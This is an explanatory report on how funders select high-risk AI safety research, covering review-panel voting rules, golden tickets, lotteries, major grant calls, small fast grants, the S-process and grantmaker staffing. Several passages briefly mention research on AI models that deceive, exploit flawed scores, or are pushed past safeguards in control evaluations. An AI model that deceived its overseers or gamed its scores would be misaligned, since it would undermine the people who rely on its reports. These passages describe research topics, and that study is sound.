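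The registered report is a disputed reform in which a journal reviews a study's plan and promises to publish the outcome whatever it is. Gross and Bergstrom predict that this will favour cautious experiments, because reviewers again judge before the result is known. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, want funders to pay for studies that journals have accepted in this way. They expect the opposite effect, because reviewers who judge a study's design without worrying about wasted money will be readier to support unconventional work. Both effects seem plausible. Guaranteed publication protects researchers if their idea fails, but only if they can first persuade reviewers that the question is worth asking.

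Paying for results afterwards, for example with prizes, removes the need to persuade sceptics in advance. But someone else then has to pay for the test, so this approach mostly helps people who already have a salary and equipment.

### How three opinions become one decision

The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose three reviewers judge each proposal independently. Each has an 80% chance of backing a safe proposal, a 40% chance of backing a promising but risky one, and a 10% chance of backing a weak one.

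| Rule | Safe | Risky | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 89.6% | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| One champion is enough | 99.2% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Under the unanimity rule, the risky proposal passes with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Under the champion rule, it fails only if all three reviewers reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, which is about twelve times as likely even though the reviewers' opinions are the same.

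The champion rule also funds many weak proposals. If 10 of 100 applications are promising and risky and the other 90 are weak, a majority rule would fund about six, including 3.5 of the promising ones on average. The champion rule would fund about 32, including 7.8 promising ones. That is about six more grants for each additional promising idea, which is reasonable for cheap pilots but probably too many for projects that need a team and a large computing budget.

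These figures also depend on reviewers forming their opinions independently. If all three always think alike, every rule passes the risky proposal 40% of the time. If they think alike half the time and independently the other half, unanimity passes it 23% of the time and the champion rule 59%. The choice of rule matters less when reviewers trained together or read each other's comments before forming an opinion.

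Many panels average their reviewers' scores. A proposal with scores of 9, 4 and 4 averages 5.7 and loses to one with three 6s, even though only the first has a strong supporter. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked active biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different patterns of scores. The researchers tended to prefer proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and the researchers with the most relevant expertise had the strongest preference. Tighter budgets weakened this preference but did not remove it. Carson and colleagues estimate that applying it to NIH-style review would change funding decisions at the margin for about 10% of projects.

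Across a large set of review panels, Carpenter and colleagues found that discussion moved about one application in ten across the likely funding line, more often down than up. Discussion therefore does not reliably rescue a proposal that divides reviewers.

Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with each other can further disadvantage risky proposals. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) once ran a pilot in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals and earned a bonus for good reviews. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) points out that the bonus depended on matching the group's consensus. A reviewer who liked a risky proposal but expected others to dislike it therefore had a reason to mark it down. This criticism is based on the pilot's rules and doesn't depend on a measured effect.

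### Golden tickets, runners-up and lotteries

A *golden ticket* limits the champion rule by letting each reviewer force through one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used the idea since 2017, and NSF proposes trials in its 2027 budget request. Reviewers would have plenty of proposals to use their tickets on. In one set of Swiss applications, 22% of the rejected proposals received a vote above the funding line from at least one reviewer.

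The published study of Villum's programme relies on interviews and surveys, so it can't show whether tickets pick better research. Wang tested the reasoning behind tickets on papers submitted between 2017 and 2024 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes individual reviewers' scores even for rejected papers. With those scores, Wang could apply several rules for rescuing some of 10,625 rejected papers and check how often other researchers later cited the papers each rule picked.

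The table shows results when each rule rescues a number of papers equal to 10% of those accepted that year. A score of zero means the rule did no better than picking rejected papers at random.

| Rule | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points |
|---|---|
| Best average score (the runners-up) | +6.6 |
| Best single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9, not clearly different from zero |
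| One unusually strong supporter (the golden ticket) | −1.1, not clearly different from zero |

The runners-up beat the golden-ticket papers by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The best single score did well only because papers with one high score also tend to have a high average. Its advantage disappeared after adjusting for the average.

This is good evidence that a lone high score is a poor guide to a paper's typical impact, but much weaker evidence against golden tickets for high-risk research. Wang measured average citations, while the case for tickets rests on rare, very large successes, which an average can hide. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, which carry less of the uncertainty that divides people over a proposal. Nobody in the study had a ticket, and a reviewer with only one might save it for a case where he or she knows something that he or she can't express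 in a score. Wang also couldn't find a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers.

In practice, programmes that let one person decide what to fund have a reasonable record so far. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects without being bound by a panel. They favour proposals that reviewers disagree about, and Goldstein and Kearney found no significant drop in short-term performance. But staff may be reluctant to use such freedom. The Good Science Project cites the example of an NSF programme that let staff award small exploratory grants without peer review from 1990 to 2006.

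Funding the runners-up is simpler, because the scores already exist. When an economic stimulus briefly gave one NIH institute more money, the institute funded 165 projects that would normally have missed the cut. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 projects that had made the cut. But this approach keeps any bias against risk in the original scores, because the runners-up are the rejected proposals that the panel collectively liked most.

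The argument for a lottery is that scores near the funding line are too noisy to justify a sharp cutoff. Graves and colleagues used scores from Australian grant applications to simulate different selections of reviewers. They found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would have missed out in some simulations, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded in every one. In one of its schemes, the Health Research Council of New Zealand now has reviewers screen out poor applications and then draws lots among the rest, an approach applicants favour by about two to one.

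A lottery works best as a supplement to the scores. Suppose there is money to fund ten of the 100 applications. Drawing all ten from the 32 proposals with at least one supporter would fund about 2.4 promising ideas on average. Funding the six with majority support first, then drawing the other four from those with a single supporter, would fund about 4.2. The second method uses what the reviewers know and still gives unpopular ideas a chance. In the initial screen, however, reviewers have to judge whether the proposed test is competent and informative. If they judge whether the idea is likely to work, most long shots will never reach the draw.

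### How far the findings apply to AI safety

The results about individual reviewers probably carry over best, because they depend on how people judge unfamiliar ideas rather than on one agency's rules. In a small field, only a few people may understand an unusual interpretability proposal well enough to assess it, and the medical school experiment suggests that they will also be its harshest critics. A specialist's score for one project and a generalist's score for another may therefore reflect different standards. A grantmaker could make the comparison fairer by asking the specialist how the proposal ranks among others they have reviewed.

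Panel rules matter less where one grantmaker decides, as in regranting. An applicant's chances then depend on how many separate people they can ask. If each of three funders has an independent 40% chance of saying yes, applying to all three gives a 78.4% chance of at least one yes, the same as under the champion rule. If all three rely on the same advisers, the chance may be little better than 40%. Several AI safety funders share donors, so there are probably fewer independent opinions than funders.

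Rejection may also be more final in AI safety than in biomedicine. Among unsuccessful applicants for NIH's Pioneer Award, 80% still pursued at least part of their idea, some with other grants and some without funding. Biomedical researchers often have a university post and several sources of money, while someone new to AI safety may have neither and may need computing power that is hard to borrow.

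The HHMI result is the hardest to transfer to AI safety. HHMI's investigators had run their own laboratories and published major papers before they were chosen, while many AI safety researchers are at the start of their careers. A five-year commitment also carries different risks in a field where the systems under study can change completely within a year or two. A funder could still tolerate early failure while making shorter commitments, for instance by promising a second six-month grant to anyone who runs the first test properly and reports the result.

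Many experiments on AI models take weeks, whereas a biomedical project can take years, so an AI researcher can sometimes run a small version of the proposed experiment first and show reviewers a result instead of a prediction. Gross and Bergstrom's model implies that this should help most when the researcher is confident in the idea and the reviewers are not.

Wang's data are the closest in subject because they come from machine learning, but citations are a poor guide to whether a safety method works. A widely cited technique might fail on the most capable models, and a decisive negative result might get few citations. AI safety funders could collect better evidence by recording each reviewer's score before any discussion and checking two years later what became of the funded and rejected ideas. With a few hundred applications a year, this would take little staff time. However, successes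 would be so rare that a funder would need many years of records to tell which selection rule finds more of them.

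## Applying for an AI safety grant with a risky idea

A researcher with a risky idea and no employer willing to pay for it can answer a large call for proposals or apply to a smaller fund that decides quickly. Large calls usually fund a team for a year or more and publish detailed criteria. Small funds mostly support one or two people for a few months, and a single grantmaker often decides whether to fund an application.

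Four large calls for proposals show what the bigger funders want from technical research. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months. Schmidt Sciences ran a call on the "science of trustworthy AI" in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads an international fund and set its terms in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. In the United States, DARPA's *AI Forge* funds university research with national security uses. The first three calls have closed, and DARPA set a deadline of 6 November 2026 for abstracts in AI Forge's second cycle. Funders will probably want similar things in later calls.

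| Call | Grant size | Length | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5M | 6 months to 2 years for a single project | Researchers, including graduate students, and organisations |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1M, or $1M to $5M and above | 1 to 3 years | Researchers and teams at universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofits |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000 to £1M | Agreed case by case | Universities, nonprofits and companies |
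| AI Forge, second cycle, 2026 | About $1.5M | 1 year | US universities |

### Topics

Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas. It especially wanted to fund eight of them and set a high bar for proposals in three. Work outside the list was eligible but had lower priority. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators already knew and did not rank areas by importance.

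The three dagger topics were new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and model designs that are easier to understand. A high-risk idea would most naturally fit under one of these. Open Philanthropy explained in its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a longer guide to the 21 areas, that these topics had attracted more interest than progress and that its staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Part of the high bar therefore came from the evaluators' limits rather than from the ideas.

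The three long shots described at the start would have fared differently. An AI system that satisfices would probably have counted as a moonshot. Reverse engineering a whole model would have fallen under finding the features that a model represents internally, an unmarked area where the funder wanted alternatives to the most popular method. Controlling systems far more capable than their overseers came closest to a starred topic, "control evaluations". But to be eligible there, a proposal needed realistic tasks, a team building safeguards and a team trying to get a hostile model past them, so the researcher would have had to turn a question about future systems into an experiment on current ones.

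Schmidt Sciences' written criteria were more open to risky ideas. Proposals had to serve its research agenda but didn't need to match any listed question, and it was most interested in large projects that would change what the field believes is possible. But those projects belonged to the $1 million-plus tier, where Schmidt applied the smaller tier's criteria more strictly.

UK AISI made innovation one of its five criteria and asked for more than incremental improvements. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its funding decisions suggest that it meant this. One project announced in its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* will test a training algorithm whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will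 get. Another applies the economics of incentives and information to AI control. However, these two projects are weak evidence that an unknown applicant could win funding with an equally unusual idea, because professors at Stanford, Yale and MIT lead them.

DARPA describes AI Forge projects as high-risk and high-reward, but applicants have to answer questions that other people have chosen. According to DARPA's request for information, the challenges came out of a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other parts of government. A researcher whose question nobody raised there has little chance. An ambitious idea about oversight would suit one challenge in the second cycle, which is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise.

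### Feasibility and track record

All these funders want a feasible plan. A risky idea can meet that requirement, because an experiment can be feasible even if its hypothesis is probably false. For example, a six-week comparison of two training methods will almost certainly produce an answer, even if the expected improvement is unlikely.

The criteria are much harder to meet when an idea's method might not work. UK AISI asked for defined objectives, a realistic method and expected outcomes within the budget and timetable. Someone who wants to reverse engineer a large model cannot honestly promise that, because nobody knows whether the available tools can do it. Such a project has a better chance if the first grant pays only for testing the method on a small model.

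Open Philanthropy similarly asked people proposing more transparent model designs to estimate separately the cost of learning whether the technique worked at all and the cost of testing whether it could compete with existing methods. For moonshots, it also offered three- or six-month planning grants, which paid mainly for writing, advice and finding partners, and in rare cases for a small pilot.

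Track record mattered most for the least conventional ideas. Moonshot applicants needed a strong record of progress in a difficult field with little feedback, which rules out most newcomers. They also had to argue that their central problems were tractable and that the real world could provide some feedback. Requiring a track record is understandable, since a reviewer who can't judge an idea has to rely on what is known about the person. UK AISI asked every applicant for up to five relevant earlier outputs, but accepted preprints, patents and products as well as publications.

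Schmidt Sciences also published common reasons proposals fail. Some lack a core focus or describe vague exploration instead of specific experiments. Others leave out what will follow if the project succeeds or what the field will learn if it fails. For a high-risk idea, explaining what the field will learn from failure matters most, because the project will probably fail.

### Institutions and payment

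An independent researcher could apply to Open Philanthropy with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. This let researchers find out with little effort whether the funder had any interest in an odd idea. They could submit as many ideas as they liked, and the funder encouraged them to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. The funder then took up to about two months to assess a full proposal.

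UK AISI listed independent teams as eligible for the Alignment Project, but the guidance required an organisation's name on the form. The payment schedule was probably a larger obstacle for these teams. UK AISI paid monthly in arrears after milestone reports, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. A team that spends £20,000 a month has to find at least that much before the first payment arrives. Two people working from home may not be able to do this, though a university usually can.

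Shortlisted applicants to UK AISI's grant programme each spent four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, and then a panel that did not include the sponsor assessed it. Working with a sponsor gives people with unfamiliar ideas time to learn which parts reviewers don't understand. UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants.

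AI Forge requires the most from institutions. Universities join its research forum before they see the solicitation, and CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* notes that individual academics could not respond to the earlier request for information. A one-year award also leaves little time to recover from a failed first attempt. Schmidt Sciences allowed up to three years, but it preferred collaborations between several laboratories and wanted the leaders of its larger projects to make them a main focus.

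### Smaller and faster grants

The smaller routes ask for less and often need only one person's approval. The table uses Manifund's figures from 1 November 2026.

| Route | Size | Who decides | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | BlueDot | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Up to $200,000 | BlueDot | 12 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | BlueDot | About 4 weeks |
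| Manifund | Up to $500,000 | One regrantor, or any donor | Sometimes days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | A small team | 6 to 8 weeks, recently longer |
| Speculation Grants | Drawn from budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 | One of about 40 "Speculators" | Faster than a full funding round |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies | Fifteen evaluators, or one direct grantor | Rounds, monthly if plans hold |

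BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, is the easiest place to get money for a first experiment. Applying for a Rapid Grant takes about 15 minutes. The 1,181 grants so far average just under $3,000, enough for computing or access to a commercial model but not for a salary. Career Transition Grants average about $59,000 and support people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Seed Grants fund new projects and organisations for 6 to 12 months.

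EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* supports individuals and organisations, and says it tolerates failure. None of its grants had appeared in the public database by 1 November, so applicants cannot yet check how much failure it tolerates.

On Manifund, an applicant posts a public proposal and any regrantor can fund it. This helps divisive ideas, because sceptics can't veto them. Posting publicly also reaches funders that have no application form, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which Manifund suggests approaching this way. However, anyone can read the idea, including people with the staff to test it sooner.

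A few other funders suit particular kinds of risky ideas. ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, accepts applications on a rolling basis, including from people outside normal academic careers. The GTR AI Safety Fund favors people over set projects, and asks for a one-to-three-page proposal and a CV. Mercor's $5 million fund is open only to institutions in the US or UK.

*Retroactive prizes* pay for research that is already finished. The Corrigibility Research Fund had awarded $75,000 in these prizes by the end of September 2026. (Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it.) Good work can win more than once, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*. But if a project is unlikely to win, the prize must be much larger than the project's cost. If an experiment costs $3,000 and has a 5% chance of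 winning, the prize must be at least $60,000 for the researcher to break even on average. A smaller prize can still reward risky work if the judges also pay for well-documented failures.

### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money through the *S-process* (S stands for simulation), which gives each evaluator, called a recommender, some independent influence over where the money goes. Lightcone Commons is building a similar system with shorter applications.

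1. **Entry.** The researcher applies for a Speculation Grant. Winning one guarantees a place in a later S-process round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had won one.
2. **Values.** Each recommender estimates how valuable the next dollar would be to each project at different levels of funding. The value normally falls as a project receives more.
3. **Discussion.** Recommenders compare their reasons and revise their estimates.
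4. **Trust.** The funder decides how much money to entrust to each recommender, again with a value that falls as the amount grows.
5. **Simulation.** Software works out how the recommenders would spend the money in turns, with each small slice going to the project that the recommender values most, given what it has already received.
6. **Final decision.** The funder reviews the results, makes adjustments and awards the grants.

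Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each and spend it in slices of $50,000. Their values for each project's first and second slices are:

| Project | Ana: first, second | Ben: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10, 6 | 7, 4 |
| Replication study | 9, 8 | 3, 2 |
| Long shot | 0, 0 | 9, 5 |

Ana goes first and funds the benchmark, which she values at 10. Ben funds the long shot, which he values at 9. Ana then funds the replication study, which she values at 9, over a second slice for the benchmark, which she values at 6. Ben values a second slice for the long shot at 5, one for the benchmark at 4 and one for the replication study at 2, so he funds the long shot again. The long shot ends up with $100,000, and the other two projects get $50,000 each.

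If the funder averaged the two opinions, the long shot would get nothing. Its first slice would have an average value of 4.5, below both slices for the benchmark (8.5 and 5) and both for the replication study (6 and 5). The S-process works like the champion rule for review panels, except that supporting one project uses up money the champion could have spent on another. The size of the grant also depends on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If Ben had only $50,000 and Ana had $150,000, the long shot would get $50,000.

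An applicant therefore needs one Speculator and at least one trusted recommender to be enthusiastic, but can get funded even if everyone else is indifferent. SFF may have made this less true in 2026. According to Manifund, $10.4 million of the $63.1 million recommended in the main round came through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". The name suggests that it averages the recommenders' opinions, which would count against divisive projects.

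A recommended grant may also go unpaid. SFF's administrators did not go ahead with some of the grants its evaluators recommended in 2026, and the fund publicly withdrew another recommendation after the announcement. The Speculation Grant is useful because it can arrive earlier.

Lightcone Commons lets some "direct grantors" award money immediately. If a project they fund does well in the next round, its first allocation repays the grantor's budget. Immediate awards speed up decisions, but the repayment rule gives direct grantors a reason to back projects they expect the other evaluators to like. A direct grantor who keeps funding ideas that no other evaluator believes in could run out of money.

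### What acceptance rates leave out

Recent rounds from UK AISI, grantmaking.ai, the Corrigibility Research Fund and Astral Codex Ten had similar acceptance rates. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications before choosing 60. The grantmaking.ai round distributed $1 million in mid-2026. Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, reports its figures in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*. *ACX Grants Results 2025* covers Astral Codex Ten's programme, which is not limited to AI.

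| Round | Applications | Funded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | 800+ | 60 | At most 7.5% |
| ACX Grants 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | 100+ | 8 | Under 8% |

A 6% acceptance rate could mean a funder turned away hundreds of good ideas or hardly any. In a round with a fixed budget, the rate depends mostly on how many people apply. Grantmaking.ai's average grant was $30,303, so its $1 million paid for 33 projects. If twice as many people had applied, the rate would have halved, even if every additional application was hopeless. Short forms and AI writing tools make hopeless applications easier to produce.

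In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and screened out 143. If all the winners were among the endorsed projects, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million more. Harms rated about a quarter of the applications he received as promising or very promising on first reading, roughly three times as many as he could fund. The applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total, and he could give at most $150,000.

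A reviewer's verdict can change on a second look. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms (2026) reports that he asked Anthropic's Claude to assess the applications separately, then reconsidered the ones on which they disagreed. He changed his mind about whether an application was promising in about 13% of cases, and more than two-thirds of those changes were downward. An endorsement is also only a reviewer's opinion of an idea, which falls far short of evidence that the idea would have worked.

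The totals also count applications instead of ideas. Harms advised many unsuccessful applicants to try Lightcone Commons, which imports proposals from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so one idea can count as three or four refusals before it gets funded. The totals omit ideas whose authors never applied, and they do not separate high-risk research from training programmes, benchmarks and other work.

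Funders sometimes reject applications for reasons other than the quality of the idea. Astral Codex Ten told unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas that it couldn't fund because it had conflicts of interest, lacked the money or couldn't evaluate the ideas in enough depth. That last reason probably affects unfamiliar ideas most.

### Cases close to the line

In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, published nine fictionalised examples of grant applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which it had accepted. Four were for technical AI research.

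| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Replace parts of a language model with readable programs, working at weekends | $6,000 |
| Study models' awareness of their situation, and how this could lead to deception, for six months | $60,000 |
| Build a benchmark for goal-directed behaviour, with three people for three months each | $65,000 |
| Develop a framework for predicting AI behaviour during a three-year PhD | $175,000 |

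All four applicants had published research or built relevant tools. A respectable record is therefore not enough to decide an application near the funding cutoff, because competing applicants have one too.

Price probably matters more at that point. Of the four, the weekend project is the closest to a high-risk idea. It would rewrite the units that an interpretability tool finds in a model as short Python programs, then measure how well the programs predict the units' behaviour and how much the model's performance drops. It might easily fail, but the failure would be obvious and the test would cost $6,000. The PhD would cost as much as 29 of these projects, and it is harder to say what result would count against its framework.

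Whether a proposal is funded can also depend on how much money the fund has at the time. In EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023), the Long-Term Future Fund reported that it had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met its usual standard, because it was unsure of its future income. Fund managers seem to have relied little on formal estimates. In a discussion under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a representative guessed that they made explicit calculations of value for 5% to 20% of grants.

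In a more recent account, Harms describes what influenced his decisions as a grantmaker. He often learned more from looking into the applicant than from reading the application. He favoured small requests because they left more money for others, and he counted obviously AI-generated prose against applicants. He admits that these habits favour researchers who are already known and may hurt brilliant outsiders who write poor applications.

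He nevertheless funded several relative newcomers. He gave $20,000 to two people who planned to spend eight weeks formalising corrigibility mathematically, though he was unsure they could make progress. He had thought their first proposal marginal, and they revised it after he told them to engage more closely with the concept. Several other winners had sent early versions, received criticism and come back with better ideas. Two had been in touch with him for months. A researcher with an unfamiliar idea may therefore gain more from an early conversation with a grantmaker than from further work on the application form.

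### Making a long shot easier to judge

An applicant can make a risky proposal easier to judge without replacing the idea with a safer one. The most useful change is to start with a cheap test. For example, a researcher might hypothesise that a model trained to satisfice (to reach a good-enough score) will exploit a flawed score less than a model trained to maximise it. Testing this with large models and many tasks might cost $150,000. The researcher could first spend $10,000 training two small open models on a few tasks with deliberate flaws in the scoring.

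In the earlier pilot example, the idea has a 5% chance of working, and the pilot passes all workable ideas and 20% of unworkable ones. The pilot therefore leads to the full project 24% of the time. The expected cost is $10,000 for the pilot plus 24% of the remaining $140,000, or $43,600, and the chance of success is still 5%. The average cost per success falls from $3 million to about $870,000. Real pilots also reject some ideas that would have worked. If this one missed a fifth of them, the chance of success would drop to 4% and the average cost per success would be about $1.06 million, still far below $3 million.

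The saving depends on stopping when the pilot fails, so the proposal should state the stopping point in advance. In this example, the researcher might agree to stop unless, on at least three of four tasks, the satisficing model exploits the flaw at most half as often as the other model while still doing the intended job. Without a threshold, a disappointed researcher can nearly always find a reason to try one more variation. The threshold also helps with funders who pay by milestone. The milestone can be completing the test and deciding whether to continue, so the researcher gets paid whatever the result.

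Finally, the researcher can commit in the proposal to publishing the results even if the idea fails, with a date and a budget for the write-up. A useful write-up would include the code, the settings tried and the most likely reason for the failure, so that others can tell whether the idea was wrong or only this version of it. This promise is easy to break once the money has run out, so the researcher can make it more credible by inviting the funder to hold back the last 10% of the grant until the write-up is public.

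## How funders choose projects when staff time is short

A grantmaker has to investigate even a well-written proposal before funding it. This means understanding the idea, talking to the applicant, settling a budget and persuading a colleague to approve the grant. If a funder's money grows faster than its staff, good ideas can be left waiting for review even when there is money to fund them.

A shortage of time also changes which ideas deserve attention. Suppose a grantmaker can spend 50 hours renewing a $10 million grant to a familiar organisation, or 20 hours investigating a stranger's $100,000 long shot, which would do three times as much good per dollar. If each dollar of the renewal does one unit of good, the renewal produces 200,000 units per hour of the grantmaker's time and the long shot produces 15,000. To match the renewal, the long shot would have to do 40 times as much good per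 dollar, or the grantmaker would have to decide on it in an hour and a half. A funder that is short of staff can therefore pass over a grant that would do more good per dollar without making a mistake.

Staff time hasn't always been the main limit. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) describes several years when grantmakers had more than enough money to fund every project they found promising. Then, within a month or two, money became the limit. Money has since become plentiful again, at least at the largest funder.

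### Coefficient Giving's money and staff

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Emily Oehlsen, who leads this work, says staff time is the main limit on its impact. She expects to keep turning down good proposals so her staff can concentrate on the most important ones.

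Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the team had three investigators for more than $140 million of grants that year. The final total was $157 million across more than 200 grants, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That is more than one grant a week for each investigator, although generalist colleagues handle the non-technical side of some large grants.

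The team and its grants had both tripled in a year, and Mendel thought each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If he is right, many good projects went unfunded when the team was smaller. But he was recruiting at the time, and the claim relies on the team's own view of its grants.

The staff's expertise matters as well as their number. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. He could assess those proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them. So if nobody on the staff knows a subject well, a funder may reject an unusual idea in it, or never invite a proposal, before anyone has formed a real opinion of the idea.

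Hiring more staff has been difficult. When Mendel got his offer, he was the only candidate left. He thinks the job suits people who could succeed in research, and most of them would rather stay in research. Frontier AI companies also compete for the same people, and Coefficient Giving says some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year there. MATS, a fellowship programme, now trains some junior grantmakers.

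Luke Muehlhauser leads the funder's AI governance and policy team. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If a strong candidate turns the job down, the position often stays unfilled.

Some readers doubted that the shortage was real. One estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers. That is 28 workers per grantmaker, or only about three organisations if a typical one has ten people. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if someone funded them. That is a better comparison, but nobody knows the number. Another reader, annoyed by repeated rejections, argued that an employer who leaves urgent posts empty because candidates lack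 "fit" can't be very short of talent.

Funders can also save time by investigating less. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Requiring fewer approvals should help divisive ideas, because each extra person who must agree makes approval less likely, as with review panels.

### Answering applications and recruiting founders

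Grantmakers can wait for applications or create projects themselves. Muehlhauser describes the second approach, *active grantmaking*, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). Staff first work out what project or organisation is missing. They then look for a suitable founder, persuade that person to take the money, and reshape the plan around the founder's strengths and views.

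The argument for seeking out projects instead of waiting for applications is that applications don't cover what the field needs. Muehlhauser wrote that funders receive no promising application for most of the work they would like to see. His examples included technology to verify international AI treaties and tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour outside the laboratory.

Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, at least at first. Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance RFP on 25 January 2026 to free staff for finding and filling gaps. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough people to do both. The RFP covered policy, law and some technical work such as model evaluations, so its closure didn't directly affect most alignment research. But it shows that a funder can close an open call even while its budget is growing.

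The change could help or hurt someone with a high-risk idea. A grantmaker who already believes in a neglected idea can look for a researcher to test it, without anyone having to persuade a panel. But an idea that no grantmaker has thought of loses one route to funding. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warns in the 2025 letter against becoming a "strategic funder" that thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

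In *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, Coefficient Giving lists organisations it would like to see, but founders can also pitch their own ideas. The funder uses talent scouts and pays for successful referrals. The smallest grants, described in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, run from $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months and pay for developing an idea and validating the approach. That could suit a risky research programme, but not a researcher who wants $30,000 and three months to settle one question, because the call is for people prepared to spend years building something. Coefficient Giving also doesn't expect to answer every submission.

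Grantmakers can answer a small request with a much larger grant. Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to start something in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. They started a company, Theorem, which later raised money from investors. The grant was 100 times the size of the request, but investigating it almost certainly took less than 100 times as long.

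### Why well-known organisations still lacked money

In a May 2026 post, Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, the writer behind the Astral Codex Ten grants, found this hard to reconcile with what he saw, because he could name five organisations he thought could use an extra $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He called the list a quick proof of concept. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.

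Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which sometimes hires him as a temporary grantmaker. These grantmakers spend a month or two looking into organisations like these and then direct millions of dollars to them. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this approach works, and why the Fund should continue if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

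1. It wants a wider range of funders, and money from other funders is scarcer.
2. It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
3. It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving funded it not long ago. The staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
4. It is in the queue for a renewal or expansion that nobody has had time to investigate.

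Only the third and fourth reasons are about staff time. Hiring wouldn't change the second, and it would help with the first only if other funders did the hiring. Muehlhauser also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmakers almost always work by responding to applications, while his new colleagues would probably spend most of their time on strategy and recruiting founders. So Coefficient Giving is short of staff time partly because of the work it wants its staff to do. It could probably spend more with the same people if they only answered applications, but it believes that new organisations are worth the extra work.

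One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each organisation. This would be even more useful for high-risk ideas. A second funder should treat an idea that nobody had time to read very differently from one that a specialist studied and rejected, but the applicant may not be able to say which happened.

### Large bets

Three grants from 2026 show what Coefficient Giving does when it is confident.

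| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | A new nonprofit for alignment theory and rigorous experiments, partly automated with AI |
| Redwood Research | More than $70M over two years | Expanding a laboratory that pioneered AI control research |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10M to start | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety |

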